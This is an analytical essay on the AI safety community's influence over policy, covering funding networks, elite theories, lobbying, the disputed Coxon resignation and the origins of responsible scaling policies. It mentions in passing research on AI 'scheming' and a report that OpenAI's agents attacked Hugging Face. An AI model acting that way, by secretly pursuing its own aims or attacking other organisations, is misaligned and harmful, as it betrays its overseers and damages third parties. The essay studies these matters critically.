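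Members also enforce obligations on one another. When three people from a single organisation were involved in a new AI startup, *casebash's Shortform*, a series of short forum posts, called it "a massive burning of the commons". The post argued that people share information freely with forecasting and evaluation groups because they trust the staff not to use it to speed up AI for profit. It had no power to stop the startup, which had already been announced, but it suggested that such groups take more care over whom they hire. Most employers in the field know one another, so a reputation for betraying trust could keep someone from getting a job. The post also acknowledged a drawback to more selective hiring, since these groups benefit from having people with a range of views.

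People who share a moral obligation may act on it in different ways. One person who fears AI may join a leading developer to make its models safer, while another with the same fear may resign from that developer. A moral community can thus supply people on both sides of a dispute about what safety requires. In that case, it makes the question more important but does not settle it.

Outsiders often compare these movements to a religion. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) likened attending a conference on advanced AI risks to sitting through another faith's service. Members would reply that they hold their beliefs as probabilities and want people to argue them out of mistakes. Both descriptions can fit Durkheim's definition of religion, because a group can treat open-minded reasoning as sacred.

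### Ahmed and colleagues on the AI safety community

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang examined how this community develops and sustains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational practices. They worked on the paper at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina's term "epistemic culture" refers to the habits and arrangements by which a field comes to count something as known.

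The study began in 2022. Ahmed said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the team first looked at the FTX Future Fund, a funder that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried had set up before his company collapsed and a court convicted him of fraud. The team then analysed four sites where the community builds its membership and produces knowledge.

Informal influence works partly through career advice and web forums. The article opens with an imagined student who acts without instructions from anyone. The student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job building language models. In the evenings, the student reads safety research that other members have posted.

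Forecasting is the second site. Members estimate when AI will match human abilities and how likely it is to cause a disaster, and an early date makes every other activity more urgent. The third site is research papers, which Ahmed said members often post on forums without peer review and build on very quickly. The fourth is prize competitions. For example, the *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* awarded $225,000 to six essays in 2023. Its stated purpose was to find considerations that might change the funder's views on AI, so a prize can reward dissent as well as agreement.

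Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into a single AI safety epistemic community. Its activities reinforce one another, and its members work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which guarantees them a continuing voice in debates about AI. They also argued that the community fuses its moral convictions with its claims to knowledge. If so, an official who accepts the community's account of what AI might do will probably adopt some of its priorities too, so expert advice and shared obligation will be much harder to separate in practice than in theory.

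In interviews, Ahmed said that most recruits she noticed had studied computing, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from physics and philosophy, and that they read the same few books. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, about people in the movement's branded clothing who said they liked the community but did not agree with all the ideas. This fits Durkheim's view that belonging to a group comes before belief in its doctrines. Others came for grants, including some computer science professors who used money from the FTX fund to free themselves from a term's teaching and gave little thought to the purposes behind it. Ahmed also said that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism, in which case an official who consulted the project would not know whose values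 informed its advice.

The study is limited as evidence about influence. The team deliberately left out parallel communities, such as university economists and climate scientists, which also have forums, prizes and a canon, so the study cannot show whether AI safety is unusual. Starting from one fund's grants probably made the community look more unified than a wider search would have. The most important limit is that the team did not trace a particular norm to see whether it would have turned out differently without the community's members. Having members in many places gives a community opportunities to influence norms, but the study does not establish that they did so.

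The article appeared in First Monday's *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue intended to criticise the AI industry. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers that were proving hard to publish and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had found some papers too negative or too sweeping, which he attributed to pressure within computing not to criticise the community. He may be right, but having sympathetic colleagues review one another's work is close to what critics dislike about AI safety.

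Ahmed's later work makes a stronger claim. *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (Science & Justice Research Center, 2025) announces a talk on "the rise of epistemic monoculture", with early findings from interviews with people who work on aligning AI with human values.

### Two other moral communities

Many researchers who study AI's effects on society belong to what Burrell loosely calls the AI ethics community. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes safety and ethics as largely parallel lines of work, with ethics focused on present harms such as bias. Members of the ethics community also feel obligated, chiefly to people whom automated systems already treat unfairly. Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the longtermist world before moving to AI ethics, told Hendrix that designers must work with the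 people their technology affects instead of deciding for them. Lazar and Nelson's *AI safety on whose terms?* put a similar challenge to the safety field, at a time when large AI companies were said to be investing in it while cutting other protective work.

Both communities have reached officials. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two documents that use "safe" in different senses. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) covered discrimination and called for independent audits. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could satisfy either one and fail the other. Alondra Nelson, who co-wrote *AI safety on whose terms?*, led the White House science office while it prepared the Blueprint, so in that case the AI ethics community had a member in the relevant office.

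Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for groups that disagree to work with together. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the word for issues ranging from civil rights to biological weapons. At Britain's AI safety summit, Vice-President Harris applied the safety community's most distinctive word to the ethics community's concerns when she asked whether explicit fake photographs made by an abusive partner were not "existential" for the woman in them. Politicians can combine the vocabularies of rival experts and leave the meaning open, which limits how much any one community decides.

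The Vatican has moral influence over AI despite having little technical expertise. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life presented the Rome Call for AI Ethics, and Microsoft, IBM, a United Nations agency and an Italian minister signed it too. The signatories endorsed six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in 2023, and representatives of several Asian religions followed in Hiroshima the next year. The Pope holds one of the world's oldest offices, but it gives him no authority over Microsoft, so the Call depends on the signatories' sense of obligation and their wish to look good.

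There is little evidence that the Call changed any company's conduct. Microsoft had published six similar principles two years earlier, so it could sign without changing course. The Call may have had more effect by making AI a proper subject for religious leaders. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who promoted the ideas behind it, later served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, which suggests that moral standing can lead to a reputation for expertise.

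### The insularity objection

Critics say the AI safety community is too closed for officials to rely on. They argue that its members learn from one another and check one another's work, so a mistake they all share may go unnoticed. Transformer makes this criticism in the most detail, and discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the field.

According to Transformer, alignment researchers often publish first on LessWrong. Its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, admits people whom existing members trust, and a job in alignment is not enough. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided ordinary academic venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy. Researchers in language processing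 complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model computes its answers, keep rediscovering published methods.

Shared assumptions may also affect how researchers read their results. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts some fifty years ago to teach apes language. Enthusiastic researchers read more into the apes' behaviour than was there. The paper warns that people who already fear rogue AI may do the same, especially as a small, overlapping group of authors writes most of the scheming papers. Its authors want stronger evidence because they take the risk seriously.

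In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked whether ten alignment papers cited independent verification of their central claims, counting a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the system. None did, but with so small a sample, the true share of papers that do could be as high as 27.8%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations properly.

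These figures are weaker than they look, because Navaie did all the coding himself and describes the exercise as a pilot for a larger study. A replication normally appears after the paper it tests, so few papers could cite one. He also had no comparison group, and he acknowledges that independent verification is limited in mainstream AI research. The pilot therefore supports the claim that alignment papers rarely come with outside checks, but not that they have fewer than papers in neighbouring fields.

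Defenders of the community's habit of publishing before peer review point to speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, by which time newer models have replaced the ones studied. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, with overworked reviewers passing papers to ChatGPT, and researchers across machine learning now publish before review. This is a good reason not to single out AI safety, though it doesn't make an unchecked result any more reliable.

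Another reply disputes that the assumptions are shared. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewer expected, and more division on important questions than an outsider might infer. This is evidence against Ahmed's claim of a monoculture, although 17 people are too few to settle the matter and the interviewer may have chosen an unusually varied group. Some interviewees named insularity as one of the community's mistakes. The field is also attracting more newcomers. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

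Even if the charge of insularity is true, it doesn't necessarily mean that the community lacks influence. Haas's criteria for an epistemic community require shared beliefs and shared tests of evidence, so any such community is close-knit to some degree. Officials may also find it easier to follow a small group with a clear message than a large profession that argues in public. Insularity gives them a reason to doubt the advice, but it reduces the community's influence only if they act on that doubt. Academics acted on such doubts for years; Krueger recalls that until quite recently most of them dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

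### Uncertain effects on policy

Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, doubted that the community had achieved much. In his judgement, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development made headlines but did nothing to slow the technology, and early regulation did not noticeably change AI companies' long-term ambitions. Ahmed thinks the community has been extremely effective at reaching the media and policymakers, but told Hendrix that the resulting policies might still change nothing. The two positions are compatible, because a community can win attention without changing outcomes.

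There is good evidence that the safety community won attention. Hendrix recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer, at one of his forums on AI in 2023, went round the room asking participants for their "p(doom)", the community's term for the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe. The question made everyone present discuss AI in the community's terms, which is the kind of influence Haas described, though it did not commit Schumer to any answer.

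Frazier partly answered his own doubts. He noted that officials in the United States, Britain, the European Union and, to a lesser extent, Japan had voiced concerns that began with the AI safety community. He also thought the community was hard to dismiss because it included people from many countries and professions, some of whom were building AI. But this breadth also weakens the argument. Frazier admitted that nobody can define the community precisely, and he mentioned people who raise similar concerns without calling themselves members. If everyone who worries about AI belongs to the community, then every safety rule shows its influence, and the claim that it shapes those rules becomes true by definition.

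A better reply is that most safety norms shouldn't be judged by whether they slow AI down. Developers can adopt a norm of testing models for dangerous abilities without slowing down, and the leading companies did. OpenAI credited METR for part of its safety policy, which is stronger evidence of expert influence than any open letter. METR's advice went to executives, who faced the same uncertainty as the government officials Haas describes and could act without waiting for a law.

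Expert influence of this kind lasts only while the people in office trust the experts. The Standard reports that many in the Trump administration believe effective altruism feeds exaggerated fears about AI. Even so, the accord Trump signed in September 2026 calls for AI companies to hire external auditors. AI safety researchers had argued for outside checks for years, but financial audits of companies are much older, so this provision may not reflect the researchers' influence.

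## The case that one small elite works through both

Officials and outside experts are often the same people at different points in their careers. Paul Christiano, for example, founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR. He later sat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to choose some of its directors, and left in 2024 to head AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. On the elite view, careers like his are typical, and a small group of people who know one another hold the important offices, run the informal networks and control the money that supports both. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether offices or networks matter more, because the same people would get their way through either.

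### Theories of a single elite

The American sociologist C. Wright Mills gave the best-known version of this view in *The Power Elite* (1956). He argued that the people at the top of the big corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch of government made the most consequential decisions in the United States. Many of them had attended the same schools and joined the same clubs, and they moved between these hierarchies. A general might retire to a company's board, and a corporate lawyer might become a cabinet secretary. Mills agreed with Weber that lasting power comes from holding a post. But he thought that people from one social circle filled the posts, so the formal separation between a company and a government department restrained them less than an organisation chart would suggest.

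Mills thought that members of the elite often reached the same conclusions without meeting because they had similar upbringings and compatible interests. He believed that they also coordinated when it suited them, but he did not consider the elite a conspiracy. He accepted that Congress and interest groups fought real battles, but only over matters of secondary importance. His claim was about his own country and time, whereas Robert Michels thought that a few leaders end up controlling every large organisation.

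The sociologist G. William Domhoff describes two networks through which such an elite could turn its preferences into policy. In the special-interest network, lobbyists, law firms and trade associations seek favours such as tax breaks for a particular company or industry. The policy-planning network deals with issues that concern most corporations. Foundations pay for research, experts at think tanks turn it into proposals, and executives debate the proposals in discussion groups. Members of these groups then testify to Congress, sit on commissions and take jobs in government.

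Domhoff's main historical example is the Social Security Act of 1935. Executives on the Business Advisory Council helped shape it, relying on experts from a small think tank, Industrial Relations Counselors. But in the same year the executives failed to change the National Labor Relations Act, which strengthened trade unions and mattered more to them. In Domhoff's theory, therefore, the elite can lose, sometimes badly.

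In *Think Tanks in America* (2012), Thomas Medvetz placed think tanks between universities, politics, business and the press. A think tank needs some scholarly credibility, some political access, donors and publicity, and too much of one can make it lose another. Medvetz thought this position gave think tanks their power, because it let them influence what officials regard as useful expertise. Scholars who are more independent then find it harder to be heard.

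In *Shadow Elite* (2009), the anthropologist Janine Wedel used the word "flexians" for people who hold overlapping roles in government, business and research, and who present whichever role suits the occasion. One of her examples is a circle of Harvard advisers and Russian officials who managed much of the American aid for Russia's privatisation in the 1990s. Some of them represented the Russian side in one setting and the American side in another. Wedel's main concern is accountability, since someone who is both an official and a consultant can often avoid answering to either their superior or their client.

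### Dahl's test and its blind spot

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, objected that these positions and connections prove only that a group could rule if its members acted together. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), he argued that a researcher should identify a definite group, find a fair sample of important decisions on which its members wanted something others opposed, and check whether they regularly got it. He also rejected studies that asked well-informed locals who ran their town, because a reputation for power may be wrong.

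Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) traced decisions about urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. Different people led in each area, with the mayor as the main exception, and the city's wealthiest families seldom took part. Domhoff later re-examined the redevelopment case and argued that business leaders and Yale had shaped the plans before the mayor adopted them. The result of a study like this can thus depend on how early in the decision the researcher starts looking.

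Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that Dahl's method covers only issues that reach a decision, but a group also has power if it can keep an issue from coming up. Opponents may stay silent because they expect to lose, or because the usual rules of debate make their complaint seem out of place. Dahl's defenders replied that anybody can allege that an issue was suppressed, since there is no decision to examine.

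In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a clean air law in 1949, but Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. U.S. Steel had lobbied little in the open, so its reputation seems to have been enough to delay the issue. For AI, this suggests looking both at who won open disputes and at which problems legislators in comparable places took up or ignored.

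### Philanthropic money in Washington

The funding of AI policy work in Washington resembles Domhoff's policy-planning network. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in October 2023, investigated Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government. More than a dozen AI fellows were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping the Senate majority leader with AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. American law allows non-profits to pay such fellows' salaries.

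Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks that officials consult. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. In 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation $5.5 million for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million for work on biosecurity. That April a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, circulated a plan to require government licences for developers of advanced AI. He wrote that it was not a RAND report and that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he wanted it kept private because it was not yet final. Alstott testified to a Senate panel in September. RAND said its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions.

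Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, fits Wedel's description of overlapping roles. He was CSET's founding director and then oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House. In September 2023, while running RAND, he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. RAND told Politico that it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts of interest and that he had no financial stake. He left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. His departure slightly supports the office view, because the duties of one post limited what he could do in another.

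The funder also had financial and family ties to the companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and by late 2026 he worked for the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). These ties matter because critics feared that the fellows would favour rules that suited the leading companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

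The people involved disputed this. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and had not bought shares, and that the group played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said it did not select applicants for their views on long-term risk or steer them towards particular offices. An earlier Open Philanthropy document had said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks but did not expect them to hold any particular worldview. Heinrich's and Blumenthal's offices said the senators made their own decisions.

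Licensing provides a rough version of Dahl's test. Alstott and Matheny recommended it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in a legislative framework. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, warned that it would entrench a few large companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners". The supposed elite therefore disagreed about one of its most important proposals, which Congress had not enacted by December 2026.

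Critics have a better case that the fellowships changed Congress's agenda. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that Congress has so little time for technology that attention to extinction would displace attention to harms from systems already in use. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts could discuss both. A test following Crenson would compare similar legislative offices with and without fellows to see whether those with fellows did less on discrimination or privacy. Without that comparison, the fellowships are good evidence of access but only suggestive evidence that the agenda changed.

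Shared funding does not fully explain why these groups agree, either. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) describes several groups that had appeared within a few months. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money from Rethink Priorities, which Open Philanthropy funded. But Eric Gastfriend said he was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself, and Daniel Colson's AI Policy Institute relied on anonymous donors from technology and finance. Both men had been active in effective altruist student groups, so some people evidently held these views before anyone offered them a grant.

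Zwetsloot said that in an ideal world government offices would employ permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. Fellowships are valuable because so few staff members understand the technology. An elite that gains influence by filling this gap could lose much of that influence if Congress hired its own specialists.

By 2026, officials in the Trump administration were attacking effective altruism by name. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that the presidential adviser David Sacks placed organisations linked to it in a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The network's money and well-placed staff had not protected it from a president who disagreed with it.

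### Companies, lobbyists and former officials

Philanthropists spend much less openly on persuasion than the companies do. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in the year to 2023, and industry organisations had hired 85% of that year's total, according to a count cited by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* In Brussels, industry accounted for 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023.

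People also move from government into industry. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU's AI Act. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought this movement between government and industry was already important, while others expected it to become important only after governments had rules to enforce.

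The study investigated how companies might capture AI regulation. Wei and colleagues defined capture as occurring only if industry influence produces a policy that harms the public interest. By this definition, a company that persuades officials to adopt a good rule has not captured them.

The lead author held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. One was with a group, so there were slightly more than 17 experts. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of channels of influence, invited them to add to it, and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

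| Channel | How it works | Interviews naming it as important or in use, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby, meet officials privately and speak at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund or promote researchers who then advise officials | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold or select what officials learn | 9 |
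| Status | Officials defer to people whose standing they admire | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give money or favours to politicians | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies deliberately slow down a rule-making body | 1 |
| Information overload | Companies send more material than officials can assess | 1 |
| Private threats | Companies threaten lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |

The high figure for agenda-setting supports Bachrach and Baratz, whom Wei and colleagues cite for the idea. Interviewees said companies told officials that regulation would help China win an arms race, and steered attention toward text and image generation and away from policing and military uses. Several also worried that voluntary policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, set the agenda for later regulation. California's law is consistent with that worry because it lets developers write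 their own safety frameworks. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can be beneficial, so a company's success in setting a default is not necessarily regulatory capture.

Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had already been captured. The majority feared that rules would be too weak, and only three discussed companies using regulation to restrict competition. This counts somewhat against the popular theory that leading developers exaggerate danger to shut out rivals, although the interviews took place before the main federal disputes of 2026.

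The counts show only how many interviews mentioned a channel, so a rarely mentioned channel could still be decisive. Wei and colleagues recruited partly through people they knew, and the list they showed interviewees may have prompted some answers. They also asked only about industry, so their results cannot show whether companies have more influence than foundations or independent researchers. Interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, and people who disagree about what the public interest requires will also disagree about which policies count as capture.

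### The opponents of safety regulation

Rich and well-connected people have spent a lot of money fighting one another over AI policy, which would be hard to explain if one elite controlled it. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would support political candidates who shared its opposition to what it considered misguided technology regulation. The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later backed Leading the Future, a fund that spends on elections. OpenAI denies responsibility for the fund, but Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* treats that denial with scorn. So when Altman endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, he did not speak for everyone with power at OpenAI.

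These opponents have informal networks too. In *The group chats that changed America* (2025), Semafor's editor, Ben Smith, reported that the investor Marc Andreessen and other technology figures had spent years talking politics with writers and activists in private groups on Signal and WhatsApp. Smith thought the chats had helped form the alliance between Silicon Valley and the new right. The groups had no authority over anybody, and members could leave at any time, as Sacks left one in April 2025 during a quarrel about Trump. The chats covered politics in general, so they are better evidence of how an alliance formed than of who wrote any particular AI policy.

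Sacks fits Wedel's description at least as well as Matheny does. He is a venture capitalist, podcast host and presidential adviser, and was formerly the White House's AI and cryptocurrency "czar". World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, a Chinese-language summary of October 2026 Washington Post reporting, describes how he used these positions together. On his podcast he argued that professional auditors, rather than non-profits, should oversee AI companies, and on social media he called METR too close to Anthropic to be independent. Trump then appointed him to the new Super Intelligence Force, along with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who had compared warnings of AI catastrophe to a death cult's philosophy. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, answered that Trump's allies were smearing anyone who wanted meaningful regulation, and that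 the public sided with the reformers.

There is unusually direct evidence of organised persuasion by Build American AI, a non-profit linked to Leading the Future. According to Obsolete, a marketing agency running its campaign offered social media personalities deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. The agency approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers such arrangements, and she reported the client, the price and the message in WIRED. This is evidence of direction because the agency was paying people to say something specific.

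*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that attacks on effective altruism are similarly meant to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. The attacks may not be working, since a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

A follower of Mills could reply that the two camps are factions of one elite. Both include wealthy technology investors, and both generally assume that private companies will go on building advanced AI. People who want public ownership of the technology, or whose main concern is discrimination, have fewer billionaires on their side. This reply is somewhat persuasive as a claim about what gets on the agenda, but anyone who makes it gives up the stronger claim that a united elite decides which safety norms prevail. The factions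 disagree about whether the government should make testing compulsory, which matters a great deal to developers.

### The alleged slowdown campaign

In October 2026, The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, claimed that effective altruists had planned a campaign for a government-mandated slowdown in AI development. It argued that they had exploited the Hugging Face attack, a July open letter from AI company employees, and Jacob Coxon's September resignation from Anthropic. It described Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace as the campaign's final step.

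Most of the evidence consists of personal and financial ties. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the open letter organisational support. Page Hedley of Guidelight had spoken at an effective altruist conference in 2016 and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, which received money from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute had supported Encode. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, had founders with accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Review printed no replies from these people or organisations.

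Grants and previous jobs are relevant to whether the groups share values. But effective altruists supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety, so these ties would probably exist even without a planned campaign. They are therefore weak evidence of a plan rather than a shared reaction to an alarming event. The same is true of Anthropic's donations to Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, two members of Congress who introduced AI bills two days after the attack became widely known. Companies commonly give money to legislators who already work on their industry.

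The timing of Coxon's announcement is stronger evidence. According to The Stanford Review, the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet Encode's general counsel and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo were among those who shared the post within 15 minutes. Coxon had clearly arranged some publicity in advance. That is normal for a newspaper interview, and it does not show who first suggested that he resign.

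In a profile carried by Hindustan Times, *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon said he had decided to leave by himself and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. They quickly spread his message. He also acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to amplify the post, according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a hostile account that drew on his Washington Post interview. He told the Post that he had not worked with any organisation on the announcement before posting it. The blogger Althouse, in *I’m real and these are my real beliefs* (2026), pointed out that this denial does not rule out help from individuals, or from organisations afterwards.

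The news site Pirate Wires then reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with Coxon. It had an email from 9 September, the day after his post, in which the firm tried to book him for an interview, and two people with knowledge of the arrangement confirmed it. The same day, a Fox News presenter asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, and he said "Not at all." If the report is right, that answer was misleading. Neither he nor the firm replied to Pirate Wires. The firm represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, but Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the firm's clients have also included the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. She is a prominent critic of effective altruism, so the client list does not point to a single cause.

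Coxon's supporters therefore did coordinate publicity for him. But the Stanford Review's claim is true only if some person or group directed the employees' letter, the technical investigation, the resignation and Amodei's essay towards an agreed end. Instructions, a shared plan or payment for particular statements would be evidence of that, as in the case of Build American AI. The Review instead cites the order of events, which has a simpler explanation. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and people who already feared such an event would naturally respond to it. The theory also needs an explanation for why Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, endorsed Amodei's essay.

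Effective altruists say nobody could have given the orders. The movement has no leader or spokesperson, and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports it but does not direct it. That only partly answers the charge, because ten people in a group chat can coordinate without a leader. Zachary Robinson, the centre's head, told Agence France-Presse, in a story carried by Khaleej Times, that people sometimes misinterpret the movement's "strange" ideas. He was also one of the first members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which ties the movement's central organisation to the company.

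The Review's own connections show how little a tie can prove. Peter Thiel, a technology investor, helped found the newspaper, and David Sacks edited it as a student. Someone using the Review's method could present the article as part of Sacks's campaign against effective altruism, even though his old editorship is no evidence that he had anything to do with it. An investigator's old forum account is likewise no evidence that the investigator took instructions from other effective altruists.

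## Where AI safety norms came from: three cases traced

To find out who influenced a norm, a researcher has to trace it from draft to draft, because friendships, grants and past jobs show only who could have influenced it. People who credit offices and people who credit networks are often thinking of different stages in a norm's history. Networks plausibly originate norms, since anyone can write a proposal, while offices plausibly keep people to them once compliance becomes burdensome. Three norms have left enough documents to test both claims: company policies on dangerous AI models, a rule that AI researchers discuss the social effects of their work, and a list of principles from a 2017 conference.

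### How process tracing works

In what political scientists call process tracing, a researcher puts dated documents in order, works out what they should show if each rival explanation were true, and asks at each step what would probably have happened without a particular person or organisation.

Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) sorts evidence by how much it can settle. An explanation must pass a "hoop test" to remain plausible, but passing proves little. For example, if an outside group gave a company an idea, the group must have had the idea before the company adopted it. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be surprising unless the explanation were true, such as a company's statement that the idea came from someone else. Its absence proves little, because companies often don't credit their advisers. Most evidence is only a "straw in the wind",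 which makes an explanation slightly more or less likely.

Later writers have put the same reasoning in terms of probability. The odds in favour of an explanation after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true, divided by its probability if the explanation is false. Suppose that companies thank an outside group in 60% of cases where the group originated a policy and 20% of cases where it did not. A thank-you then triples the odds that the group was the originator. If companies thanked outside groups equally often in both cases, a thank-you would leave the odds unchanged. Nobody knows the real percentages, but the formula shows why a document that fits every theory is weak evidence for any of them.

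It is harder to establish what would have happened in 2023 without a particular research group. The best available evidence is whether other people were proposing the same thing at the time, and what companies did before and after an office holder set a deadline.

### The first frontier safety policies

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. A week later ARC's evaluation team, which became METR that December, published its own general account of such policies. Although Anthropic published first, its announcement credited the team with "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired its approach. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, repeated the credit in front of government ministers six weeks after the policy's release. Companies usually prefer to present good ideas as their own, so this credit is close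 to conclusive evidence that the framework came from the team. The evidence is slightly weaker than it looks because an independent group's name also made the policy more credible.

In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a responsible scaling policy states which AI abilities a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. A good policy has five parts:

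- limits, the test results that would show that further scaling may be unsafe;
- protections, the security and other measures needed to contain the risk;
- evaluation, the procedure for catching warning signs early;
- response, including a readiness to pause;
- accountability, the means by which outsiders can check that the developer is keeping its word.

METR gave Paul Christiano credit for much of the content and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with the wording.

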